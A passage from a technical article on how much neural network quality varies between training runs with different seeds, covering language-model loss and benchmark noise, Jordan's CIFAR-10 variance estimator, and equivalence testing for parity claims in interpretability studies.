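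Both numbers are useful if researchers state which one they are reporting. The larger one, which includes failed runs, describes the recipe, while the smaller one is the right one to use when comparing two healthy networks. Van der Wal and colleagues plot accuracy as a median with an interquartile range (the range of the middle half of the runs), which two bad runs in ten barely affect. Researchers who leave a failed run out of a study of internals should base that decision on loss, and preferably make it before anyone has computed the structural measure.

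It is unclear from these data whether larger models fail more often. Both failures occurred at the largest size, but if all fifty runs had been equally likely to fail, two failures would have been in the same size group 18% of the time.

### How much the loss varies

Healthy runs of a well-behaved recipe can have nearly identical losses. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) tested an output component that lets a model copy tokens from earlier in the text. They trained 135-million-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, with and without the component, for three kinds of attention, using three seeds for each of the six recipes. The ordinary model with full attention had a validation perplexity of 16.33 ± 0.03, a spread of about 0.0018 nats. Across their main recipes, the standard deviation of perplexity ranged from 0.015 to 0.037, or about 0.001 to 0.0023 nats. This is close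 to the 0.0025 nats that Summers and Dinneen found for a much smaller language model with a perplexity of 75.

With so little noise, three seeds can be enough to establish quite small improvements. The copying component lowered perplexity by 0.50 (about 0.03 nats) with full attention, well over ten times the standard deviation. Godey and Artzi report that their design's advantage over other ways of combining copying with ordinary prediction was only about one to two standard deviations, and they say they chose it for convenience rather than performance.

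Other recipes are noisier. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (Kirouane, 2026) compared small Greek and English language models with different mixers, the components that move information between tokens. The models had 54 million to 759 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. Eight recipes had three seeds each, and a seed changed both the initial weights and the selection and order of the training text. The standard deviation of validation loss across seeds ranged from 0.0041 to 0.0172 nats in Greek and from 0.0049 to 0.0106 nats in English.

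The largest of these values belongs to a hybrid model with three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and it comes mostly from one run. The mean Greek loss was 3.1545, but seed 42 ended at 3.1741. The mean, the standard deviation and that one value imply that the other two runs were only about 0.006 nats apart. Their standard deviation is about 0.004, the same as that of the ordinary attention model. None of Kirouane's runs broke down as the Pythia outliers did, but seed 42 was 0.02 to 0.03 nats worse than the other two, which was enough to quadruple the estimated standard deviation.

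The variation between runs would also have been enough to mislead a study with one seed. At seed 42, the attention model beat the hybrid by 0.019 nats in Greek. The hybrid was better at the other two seeds, and the average difference over all three was 0.0009 nats. Anyone who compared the internals of the two seed-42 networks would have seen a quality gap larger than the one in the invented example and attributed it to the architecture.

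Kirouane's figures don't show that some of the recipes are noisier than others. If eight recipes had the same true spread and each standard deviation were estimated from three runs, the largest estimate would typically be about five times the smallest. In Kirouane's figures, the largest is about 4 times the smallest in Greek and about 2 times in English.

The contrast between the two studies is much better evidence that the recipe matters. Averaging the variances over recipes gives a typical standard deviation of about 0.011 nats in Greek and 0.008 in English for Kirouane's models, and about 0.0016 for Godey and Artzi's. A fivefold difference between averages over 16 or more runs is hard to attribute to chance. The cause could be batch size, since small batches make each weight update noisier, and Kirouane's models were trained on 8,192 tokens per update while Godey and Artzi's were trained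 on about a million. But the studies also differ in training length, data and validation text, and neither varied batch size by itself.

In the invented example, if results from the team's recipe vary as little between runs as Godey and Artzi's, a gap of 0.015 nats is more than six times the standard deviation of a difference between two runs. If they vary as much as those of Kirouane's Greek models, the gap is about one standard deviation. The two studies cover overlapping model sizes, so the team cannot take $s$ from a paper just because its models are similar in size.

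Different recipes may share some of the run-to-run variation. Kirouane trained the recipes with matching seeds, which also matched the amounts of text from each source. For the hybrid and a version with sixteen expert subnetworks, of which each token uses only a few, the difference in English loss had a standard deviation of 0.004 nats across the three pairs. It would have been about 0.013 nats if the runs had varied independently. Matching helped less in Greek and made almost no difference when Kirouane compared the hybrid with the attention model, so it does not reliably remove noise.

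Confidence intervals computed from the test text leave out between-run variation. Kirouane resampled the test documents 2,000 times to see how much the average difference in loss between two recipes depended on the choice of documents. For the attention model and the hybrid, the resulting 95% interval in Greek extended about 0.0016 nats on either side, while the difference varied from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.0148 nats. When a study has only one run per recipe, a narrow interval of this kind shows how precisely the study measured the loss of those particular networks but gives no information about how another pair of runs would have turned out.

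### Benchmarks are noisier, some far more than others

For models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, *Physics of Language Models* reports that changing the random initialization or data order can swing benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. The 2-point improvements that papers on new architectures often present as progress can therefore be luck. A swing is closer to a range than to a standard deviation, so it should not go straight into a formula for $s$. The same work attributes part of the noise to abilities that models of this size have not yet acquired. One test gives the birth years of three people, states that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the others' birth years. All the models could only guess, so differences in their scores contain no information about the architecture. Skills that models are only beginning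 to learn also add noise, because whether a given run acquires them can depend on chance when the training data contain few examples of intermediate difficulty.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* gives scores for each seed. Its 3-billion-parameter baseline, trained three times on 21 billion tokens, averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on ten tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. On individual tasks, the standard deviation was 0.15 points for PIQA, 0.35 for HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text), 0.8 for COPA (cause and effect) and 1.0 for OpenBookQA (science questions). Some of this variation comes from the limited number of questions in a test rather than from real differences between the networks.

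Overall scores on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, varied by 1.6 points across the runs. On its questions about words such as "any" and "ever", which are acceptable only in certain contexts, the networks scored 58.5, 66.1 and 66.5. A researcher comparing the first network with either of the others might have looked for a circuit to explain a difference of about 8 points in grammatical knowledge, even though both networks were trained with the same recipe.

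Each of these scores is an average over six checkpoints from the second half of training. This removes some of the fluctuation within a run, so scores from the final checkpoint alone would probably differ more between seeds.

The table collects the between-run standard deviations, with perplexity converted to nats. The values for the 3-billion-parameter models follow from the three published scores.

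| Source | Models | Measure | Between-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | One small language model | Test loss (perplexity 75) | About 0.0025 nats |
| Godey and Artzi | 135M parameters, six recipes, three runs each | Validation loss (perplexity about 16) | 0.001 to 0.0023 nats |
| Kirouane | 54M to 759M, eight recipes, three runs each | Greek validation loss | 0.0041 to 0.0172 nats |
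| Kirouane | The same models | English validation loss | 0.0049 to 0.0106 nats |
| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* | 3B, one recipe, three runs | Loss on repeated word lists | 0.025 nats |
| | The same models | Average of ten tasks | 0.25 points |
| | The same models | HellaSwag | 0.35 points |
| | The same models | OpenBookQA | 1.0 point |
| | The same models | BLiMP, overall | 0.8 points |
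| | The same models | BLiMP, "any" and "ever" | 4.5 points |

Whether loss is steadier than benchmarks depends on the size of the differences a study is meant to detect, because loss is measured in nats and benchmark scores in percentage points. Godey and Artzi's component improved the loss by well over ten standard deviations. In the 3-billion-parameter models, starting with synthetic data raised HellaSwag by an average of 3.2 points, about nine standard deviations of the baseline. The average gain on OpenBookQA was 0.7 points, less than one standard deviation. HellaSwag is therefore almost as useful as loss for detecting a change of this kind, while OpenBookQA with a few seeds would be nearly useless.

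Loss can also vary between runs. The word-list test gives a model a list of nouns and then the same list again, and measures the loss over the whole text. The three baseline runs scored 3.150, 3.101 and 3.113 nats. Their standard deviation of 0.025 is about ten times the usual figure for ordinary text in the less variable recipes. Induction circuits repeat earlier sequences, so two networks with the same held-out loss may still differ noticeably in the ability that a study of these circuits examines. It would be sensible for such a study to report the loss on repeated text as well.

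Averaging over tasks reduces run-to-run noise only to the extent that the noise is uncorrelated across tasks. In the 3-billion-parameter runs, the standard deviation of the average is about what uncorrelated tasks would produce, although three seeds are too few to establish this. In PolyPythias, the noise was partly shared across tasks. Van der Wal and colleagues report the variance of each run's average rescaled score over four tasks. Because every task has a variance of one after rescaling, this figure depends only on how strongly the tasks are correlated. It implies an average correlation between tasks of about 0.4 to 0.8 at the four smaller sizes and 0.97 at 410 million parameters, where the worst run did badly on every task, so adding more benchmarks would not have averaged out its effect.

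### Larger models

Evidence quickly becomes scarcer as models get larger. Godey and Artzi estimated the variation between seeds by repeating their 135-million-parameter runs, which took about 50 GPU-hours each, rather than their 1.7-billion-parameter runs, which took about 900 hours each on newer hardware. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* repeated two recipes at 3 billion parameters and trained everything else once, including its 7-billion-parameter models. One 3-billion-parameter run took about 1,136 GPU-hours, and the experiments at that size used more than a trillion tokens in total.

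The largest repeated runs here are the ten by Madaan and colleagues, each of which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. Developers of leading models often train on tens of trillions of tokens. None of these studies measures how much the loss of such a model would change with another seed, or how often a run would fail if nobody intervened.

Quality could vary either more or less between runs at larger scale. Large batches should make training less noisy, and the 3-billion-parameter runs, which used 2 million tokens per update, had steady benchmark averages. *Physics of Language Models* also reports that some differences between architectures that were hard to see at 1.3 billion parameters became clear in preliminary runs with up to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. This could be because there was less noise, or because the differences themselves grew.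 But the only clear failures in PolyPythias came at its largest size, with batches of 2 million tokens, so large batches did not prevent them.

Van der Wal and colleagues tested whether small models can stand in for large ones. They fitted the hidden Markov model to runs of a smaller size, applied it to the 410M runs and used the resulting state counts to predict final accuracy. Hidden Markov models fitted at 31, 70 and 160 million parameters explained more than 95% of the variance, while the one fitted at 14 million explained 18%. This is encouraging for transfer from 31 million to 410 million parameters, a factor of about 13, but much of the variance came from one failed run. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters is also at least several hundred times the size of the largest Pythia model here, a much bigger gap than the 29-fold range these runs cover.

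## Hundreds of thousands of runs: how much of the variation is real

A run that scores higher than others of the same recipe may have produced a better network, or the network may only have been lucky with the test questions. The standard deviations in the previous section mix the two. A study that uses quality as a control must first separate them, because a network that was merely lucky on 10,000 test pictures has no extra quality that could explain its internal structure. Jordan separated them by training one small image classifier hundreds of thousands of times, in a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

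### One classifier, trained 240,000 times

Jordan trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 passes through the data, with 60,000 runs at each length. The networks given 0 passes were untrained, so their accuracy was near chance.

| Passes through the data | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
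| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

(The 0.45 points given earlier for four passes come from a separate training program, which Jordan wrote to control the three seeds one at a time.)

After 64 passes, the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the luckiest seeds exceeded 95%, making over a tenth fewer errors than average. To test whether that advantage carries over to new pictures, Jordan split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves and scored every run on both. A better network should do well on both halves. Runs that did well on one half usually did well on the other after four passes, but after 64 passes this correlation had almost vanished. Of the 60,000 runs, the one that did best on the first half was no better than average on the second.

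The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half of the pictures beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, those runs had led by about 0.27 points on the first half, so more than 90% of their lead disappeared on new pictures.

The same holds for single pictures. After 64 passes, 36.2% of runs classified one test picture correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two errors were independent, $0.362 \times 0.607 = 21.97\%$ of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of test pictures, only five deviated from independence by more than two points. A long training run therefore behaves much like 10,000 coin tosses, one per picture, each with its own bias. Jordan simulated those tosses and got a standard deviation of 0.145 points, against 0.149 in the real runs. For four passes,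 the simulation gave 0.22 points and the real figure was 0.56, so the errors of short runs must be correlated.

### Subtracting the coin tosses

Jordan turned this comparison into an estimator of the real variation. Let $e_i$ be 1 if a run gets test picture $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The error rate on a test set $S$ of $n$ pictures is $E_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i$. With the test set fixed, its variance over runs is

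$$\mathrm{Var}(E_S) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}(e_i) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i \neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

The first term is the coin-toss noise. If a share $\varepsilon_i$ of runs gets picture $i$ wrong, then $\mathrm{Var}(e_i) = \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. The term adds up $n$ such variances and divides the sum by $n^2$, so this noise shrinks as the test set grows.

The covariances contain the real differences. Define a network's true error as its error rate over an endless supply of pictures from the same source, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the true error over runs. Since the true error is an average over pictures, its variance equals the average covariance between the errors on two pictures drawn at random. The second term adds up $n(n-1)$ covariances, each with an expected value of $\sigma^2$, so its expected value is $\frac{n-1}{n}\sigma^2$. Solving for $\sigma^2$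 gives the estimator:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(E_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

The estimator is unbiased: its average over all possible test sets is $\sigma^2$. Jordan's appendix also gives it as an average covariance, but that formula sums over ordered pairs and divides by the number of unordered pairs, which doubles the result, so the version above is the safe one to program.

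After 64 passes, the rounded figures give a true variance of $0.149^2 - 0.145^2 \approx 0.0012$, or a standard deviation of about 0.034 points. Jordan's unrounded estimate of the true standard deviation is 0.033 points, compared with 0.52 points after four passes. The true variance is about 250 times smaller after the longer training and makes up only a twentieth of the variance on the test set.

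Jordan needed this many runs because the real part of the variance is so small. A variance estimated from $R$ runs has a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/R}$. With 800 runs the error is 5%, which is as large as the quantity Jordan wanted to measure. It falls to about 0.6% with 60,000 runs, but with ten runs it is nearly 50%, and $\hat\sigma^2$ can easily come out negative. A small study can still use the estimator where real differences dominate, but it should divide by $R-1$ rather than $R$ in both variances, because dividing by $R$ makes the coin-toss term too small.

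### Why the noise can be predicted

The coin-toss noise follows from class-wise calibration, a property that Jiang and colleagues described in 2021 and that trained classifiers roughly satisfy. If a recipe is calibrated, about 30% of the pictures that 30% of runs label "cat" really are cats, and the same is true for every other class and percentage.

With two classes, the variance then takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose a share $q$ of runs labels a picture positive. By calibration, the picture is positive with probability $q$, in which case a share $1-q$ of runs is wrong, and negative with probability $1-q$, in which case a share $q$ is wrong. The expected error rate is

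$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

The variance of the error over runs is $q(1-q)$ in either case, exactly half the error rate. Averaging over pictures and dividing by $n$ gives Jordan's formula,

$$\mathrm{Var}(E_S) \approx \frac{\text{error}}{2n}$$

which leaves out the true variance because it is so small after long training. With an error rate of 10% on 10,000 examples, the variance is $0.1/20{,}000 = 0.000005$ and the standard deviation is 0.22 points. Two runs of that recipe would typically differ by about 0.3 points on the test even if they were equally good.

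The textbook formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ gives 0.30 points for a single run here. This is too high because it includes the variation from choosing the test images, which are the same for every run. Jordan tested both formulas on 511 two-class tasks made by sorting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. The new formula explained 99.6% of the differences in standard deviation between tasks, and the mean squared error of its predicted variances was one-seventieth of the textbook formula's.

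For $k$ classes, Jordan proves only a lower bound on the variance, $\text{error}/(nk)$. On ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10, this bound gives a standard deviation of 0.075 points, half the measured value. Calibration could also fail on a language benchmark. If all runs share the same wrong default answer, as van der Wal and colleagues suspect the Pythia models do early in training, they agree almost completely despite being wrong, so their test scores vary less than the formula predicts.

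### When runs really do differ

Jordan found two kinds of exception, unstable training and unfamiliar test data. BERT-large is the unstable case. Jordan fine-tuned (further trained) the two standard sizes of pretrained BERT 1,000 times each on a small task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller one, BERT-base, had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set but a true standard deviation of 0.21, so only about 7% of the variance was real. For BERT-large the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so about 86% was real. Keeping the best of many BERT-large runs therefore gives a better network, while doing the same with BERT-base mostly overfits the validation set.

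Fine-tuning a modern language model can also produce real differences between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs of one recipe with different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 Greek questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The usual sampling error for such a test is ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and test-set noise explains at most 15% of the variance. The low-scoring run also did not answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

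The other exception concerns test data that differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The true standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation pictures, 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, and about 0.18 on two other shifted test sets. Doing well on one shifted set was mostly unrelated to doing well on another. Two sets that both contain many sketches shared 14% of their variance, and every other pair of test sets shared less than 1%. So these networks differ in how well they handle any particular kind of unusual picture, but they can't be ranked from better to worse in general.

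*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of a language model adapted to recognise speech, found a similar pattern. The standard deviation between seeds, as a percentage of the average word error rate, was 1.1% on easy speech of a familiar kind, 4.7% on hard speech of the same kind and 18.6% on Common Voice, whose recordings come from a different source. The study attributes most of the last increase to the change of source. To check whether the spread was test-set noise, it used 8,998 utterances instead of 2,333 to test how unequally the model serves speakers with different accents. The sampling interval became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219. Four times the data should narrow an interval only about twofold, so the larger set probably also had a better balance of accents, but test-set noise would have shrunk in any case.

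Small models trained for interpretability research may well be among the exceptions. Many train briefly, and a language model typically sees each text once and stops while its loss is still falling, which is closer to Jordan's runs of four passes over the data than to those of 64. High learning rates add to the risk. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the standard deviation on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated true variance rose fivefold. For language models of 111 million parameters, *Straight to Zero* (2025) found very little variation over five seeds except at the highest learning rates with no decay, where the loss sometimes spiked and did not fully recover. Researchers also often probe models with artificial text unlike the training data, such as repeated lists of random words. In the 3-billion-parameter runs described earlier,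 the loss on word lists was unusually variable, as the ImageNet results would suggest.

The Pythia runs give more direct evidence of real differences between networks. Chance variation on one test should be unrelated to chance variation on another, but the scores from van der Wal and colleagues were positively correlated between tasks. Ten runs per size give only rough estimates of these correlations, but they were positive at all four of the smaller sizes, which is hard to explain if the networks differed only by luck on the test sets.

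### From accuracy to language-model loss

Jordan points out that the proof of the estimator holds for any measure of error, so the loss on a text can replace $e_i$. The two-class formula does not carry over, because it applies only to answers that are either right or wrong. The estimator still requires test items drawn independently from one source. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the natural item is a document or a separate chunk of text, and $n$ is the number of chunks rather than tokens.

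We can estimate the size of the noise from Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They compared Pythia models of 410 million parameters, trained with different seeds, on 10,000 texts averaging 972 bytes. For each text, take the difference between the log-probabilities that two models assign to it. The variance of that difference over texts is about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models, which averaged 0.11 bits per byte. The rest is arithmetic:

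- The divergence per text is $0.11 \times 972 \times \ln 2 \approx 74$ nats.
- The variance of the difference is about 148, and its standard deviation is about 12 nats per text.
- With four bytes per token (an assumption), a text has about 243 tokens, so the standard deviation is about 0.05 nats per token.
- Averaged over 10,000 texts, the sampling error of the gap between two runs is $0.05/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.0005$ nats.

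Each of the two runs contributes half of the variance, so the noise in one run's loss is $0.0005/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.00035 nats.

| Test texts | Tokens | Noise in one run's loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24,000 | 0.0035 |
| 400 | 97,000 | 0.0018 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 million | 0.00035 |

The steadiest recipes in the previous section had a between-run standard deviation of about 0.0018 nats. On 2.4 million tokens, noise would make up about 4% of that variance, so nearly all of the measured spread would be real. On 100,000 tokens, noise alone could produce a spread of that size. These noise estimates are probably somewhat low, because Kishino and colleagues removed the 3% of texts with the most erratic log-probabilities and left out the two failed seeds. They are still of the right order of magnitude, since Kirouane's resampling of Greek test documents implies a sampling error of about 0.0008 nats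 for the gap between two architectures.

For loss, the situation is nearly the reverse of that for CIFAR-10 accuracy. *Straight to Zero* measures validation loss on 1.1 billion tokens and concludes that any significant variation between its runs must come from training. Even when the variation is real, it can be very small. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a study of training with four-bit numbers, repeated one recipe three times on a trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Madaan and colleagues used per run. The validation losses of its 8-billion-parameter model differed by at most 0.064%, which would be about 0.0013 nats at a loss of 2.

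If the team in the invented example used a test set of a few million tokens, its gap of 0.015 nats is about thirty times the sampling error, so the two networks do differ in quality on that kind of text. The test can't show whether the optimizer or the seed caused the difference.

Two runs can have almost the same loss and still make quite different predictions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve that gives a single 300-million-parameter network a loss of about 3.60 nats. Averaging the predictions of three such networks, which differed only in seed, brought the loss below 3.43. The networks must have made different errors for averaging to help so much. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the disagreement between seeds is largest for rare words and for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and that on rare words the Pythia models ended training further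 apart than they began. A test set full of technical vocabulary therefore needs more text to reach the same precision.

### Benchmarks with a few hundred questions

On a small benchmark, noise can easily exceed the real differences between networks. With 300 yes-or-no questions and an error rate of 30%, Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3/600}$, or 2.2 points, among equally good networks. Reducing this to 0.25 points would take 24,000 questions.

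*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) examined eight seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Answers varied most between seeds on questions where the right answer and the best wrong one had nearly equal scores. The paper also warns that a benchmark can look stable simply because the model is guessing. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, which gives a variance of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for an answer that is right half the time.

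Repeating the training with different seeds also doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test questions, because every run is tested on the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and distinguishes it from prediction noise, the variation in answers to a fixed set of questions. Changing the seed reveals only prediction noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang calculates that two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant, if the analysis ignores that both were given the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

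*Feedback Shortcut* (2026) includes both sources of variance when it compares two designs of a 135-million-parameter language model. It computes the variance over three seeds per design, estimates the variance over questions by resampling them 2,000 times, and adds the two. On code, the new design improved the loss by 0.0121 bits per byte, with a 95% interval from 0.0058 to 0.0183. On question answering, the improvement looked larger, at 0.0188, but the interval included zero (−0.0033 to 0.0409). The sum counts part of the noise twice, because answers that vary by seed also add to the spread over questions. The intervals are therefore slightly too wide, which is safer than too narrow.

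No published study seems to have repeated Jordan's full analysis on pretrained language models. The PolyPythias checkpoints would allow a rough version with ten runs per size. That might be enough for loss, since most of the variance in loss should be real.

### Matching on a noisy score

The share of the variance between runs that is real also determines how well a score works as a control. Call this share the reliability,

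$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + v/n}$$

where $v$ is the average variance over runs of the error or loss on a single item. For Jordan's 64-pass classifiers, $\lambda$ is about 0.05. If a structural measure depended on true quality, its slope against test accuracy across those runs would come out about twenty times too small. A researcher who finds no correlation between accuracy and structure over a handful of such seeds has learned almost nothing about whether quality matters. For language-model loss with a real spread of 0.0018 nats, $\lambda$ is about 0.96 on 10,000 texts and 0.5 on 400.

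Matching two recipes by picking runs with equal test accuracy also fails when reliability is low. Suppose recipe A averages 94.4% and recipe B 94.1%, and a team picks one run of each that scored 94.25%. With a reliability of 0.05, the expected accuracies on new pictures are 94.39% and 94.11%, so nearly the whole gap remains. Scoring the pair on a second test set that wasn't used to choose them would reveal the problem.

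## Statistical inference from a few runs

Recipes of different quality can produce runs with equal test scores, so researchers have to compare averages over several runs of each recipe. Language-model studies often have only three runs per recipe. The conclusions that three runs can support depend on the between-run standard deviation, which researchers usually have to estimate from the same three runs.

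### How well a few runs measure the spread

Suppose that the losses of $n$ runs follow a normal distribution with true standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the runs give an estimate $s$. Then $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ has a chi-square distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of $n-1$ squared standard normal variables. If $\chi^2_{0.025}$ and $\chi^2_{0.975}$ are the values that cut off its lowest and highest 2.5%, the 95% interval for $\sigma$ is

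$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

For three runs, the two cut-offs are 7.38 and 0.0506, so the true standard deviation could be from about half to about six times the estimate. The table also gives two figures, discussed below, for comparing the average losses of two recipes.

| Runs per recipe | 95% interval for $\sigma$ | Smallest significant difference | Half-width of the 90% interval for the difference |
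|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.52s$ to $6.3s$ | $2.27s$ | $1.74s$ |
| 5 | $0.60s$ to $2.9s$ | $1.46s$ | $1.18s$ |
| 10 | $0.69s$ to $1.8s$ | $0.94s$ | $0.78s$ |
| 50 | $0.84s$ to $1.25s$ | $0.40s$ | $0.33s$ |

The interval for three runs is lopsided because three runs can easily give similar results by chance. Godey and Artzi found a spread of 0.0018 nats for their ordinary full-attention model. On its own, that estimate is compatible with a true spread of 0.011 nats, as large as the typical spread of Kirouane's noisy Greek models.

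Pooling several recipes makes the estimate of spread much more precise. Godey and Artzi ran six recipes three times each, which gives 12 degrees of freedom and narrows the interval around their typical standard deviation of 0.0016 nats to between 0.0011 and 0.0026. This assumes that all six recipes have the same true spread, which seems reasonable for variants of one small model but much less so for, say, two optimizers at different learning rates.

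All these figures also assume normality, and failed runs violate that assumption badly. In the earlier example, where 4% of runs fail, the standard deviation over all runs is 0.02 nats, but three runs will usually give an $s$ near 0.002. The upper limit of the nominal 95% interval is then near 0.013, below the true value.

More runs help only slowly. The relative standard error of $s^2$ is roughly

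$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa-1}{n}}$$

where the kurtosis $\kappa$ measures how heavy the tails of the distribution are. It is 3 for a normal distribution and about 23 in this example. With fifty runs, the error is about 66%, against 20% for normal losses, so fifty runs of this recipe measure the variance about as well as five runs of a well-behaved one.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show parity

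A study can't rule out quality as an explanation just because a t-test on the losses of its two recipes gives a p-value above 0.05. The test divides the difference in average loss by its standard error, $s\sqrt{2/n}$, where $s$ is now the pooled standard deviation of the two recipes. With three runs per recipe, the ratio has to exceed 2.78 to be significant, so the test would miss any difference below $2.27s$.

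The test therefore often misses large differences. With three runs of each recipe, it detects a true difference of one standard deviation only 16% of the time, and a difference of two standard deviations 46% of the time. If $\sigma = 0.01$ nats and one recipe is 0.02 nats worse than the other, the study would more often than not report no difference, even though this gap is larger than the 0.015 nats in the invented example.

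Fewer runs and noisier training both make a non-significant result more likely, so treating such a result as evidence of parity also gives teams an incentive to run worse experiments.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim of parity. The researchers first choose an equivalence margin $m$, the largest difference in loss that they are willing to treat as no difference. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the recipes' average losses. There are two ways for parity to fail,

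$$\delta \le -m \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \ge m$$

and the researchers try to reject each with a one-sided t-test at the 5% level. Rejecting both amounts to finding that the whole 90% confidence interval

$$\bar L_A - \bar L_B \;\pm\; t_{0.95}\, s\sqrt{2/n}$$

lies between $-m$ and $m$. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses one tail of 5%.) If the recipes really differ by $m$ or more, the chance of wrongly declaring parity is at most 5%. Drug regulators use the same procedure to decide whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original.

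The last column of the table gives the half-width of that interval. With three runs per recipe it is $1.74s$, so parity cannot be shown within a smaller margin, even if the two observed averages are identical. The half-width falls to $1.18s$ with five runs and $0.33s$ with fifty. If the observed averages differ, the smallest margin that can be shown increases by the size of the difference.

A difference can be significant and still lie within the margin. With fifty runs per recipe, a gap of $0.5s$ is significant, and its 90% interval extends from $0.17s$ to $0.83s$, within a margin of $s$. The recipes then differ in quality, but by too little to matter, provided there was a good reason to choose $s$ as the margin.

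### Choosing the margin

Usually there is no such reason. A margin of one standard deviation between runs makes the criterion more lenient for noisy recipes, even though noise between runs has nothing to do with how large a quality gap must be to distort a structural measure. A fixed convention such as 1% of perplexity is also unrelated to the size of that gap.

The margin should come from the structural measure. If the measure changes by $b$ for each nat of loss (the slope discussed earlier), and the researchers will tolerate quality explaining at most a share $f$ of the structural difference $\Delta S$, then

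$$m = \frac{f\,|\Delta S|}{b}$$

In the invented example, $\Delta S$ is 0.05. With the cautious slope of 0.9 per nat and a tolerated share of one fifth, the margin is $0.2 \times 0.05/0.9$, or about 0.011 nats. The gap between the team's two networks is 0.015 nats, which already exceeds this margin. If repeated runs confirmed a gap of that size, the team would have to adjust for quality instead of relying on parity.

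How many runs would the team need if the optimizers were in fact equally good? The test passes when the observed difference is smaller than the margin minus the half-width. For larger samples the half-width is about $1.645\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, and 80% of observed differences between equally good recipes fall within $1.28\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ of zero. Setting the margin equal to the sum of the two gives

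$$n \approx 17\left(\frac{\sigma}{m}\right)^2$$

runs per recipe for an 80% chance of success. With a spread of 0.011 nats, as in Kirouane's Greek models, that is 17 runs, or about 18 once we allow for having to estimate $\sigma$. With the 0.0018 nats of Godey and Artzi's models the formula gives less than one run, and three per recipe are plenty. The same claim of parity thus costs about 36 training runs in one setting and six in the other.

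Researchers should fix $m$ before they look at the losses. If they don't yet know the structural difference, as will often be the case, they can use the smallest difference they would find interesting. If nobody knows the slope, there is no principled margin, and the most useful thing to report is the 90% interval for the difference in loss, so that readers can apply their own slope later.

### A real case with three pairs of runs

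In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how induction circuits form in hybrid models, which alternate recurrent layers with attention layers. In one experiment they changed only the initial weights. Their SoftPrior initialization scales the short filters in the recurrent layers so that most heads start with a bias towards the previous token, which an induction circuit needs. They trained models with the default and SoftPrior initializations at two sizes with seeds 42, 43 and 44, and compared perplexity on about 3 million tokens.

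| Parameters | Default (mean ± SD) | SoftPrior (mean ± SD) | Difference for each seed | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79M | 41.68 ± 2.25 | 43.33 ± 2.59 | +0.81, +3.44, +0.71 | +1.65 |
| 318M | 29.63 ± 4.80 | 27.68 ± 1.56 | −5.75, −0.74, +0.63 | −1.95 |

Because the runs come in pairs with the same seed, the analysis can use the three differences and ignore the perplexities themselves. At 79 million parameters the differences have a standard deviation of 1.55, so their mean has a standard error of $1.55/\sqrt{3} = 0.894$. Three pairs leave two degrees of freedom, for which the critical value is 4.303. The smallest significant difference is therefore

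$$4.303 \times 0.894 = 3.85$$
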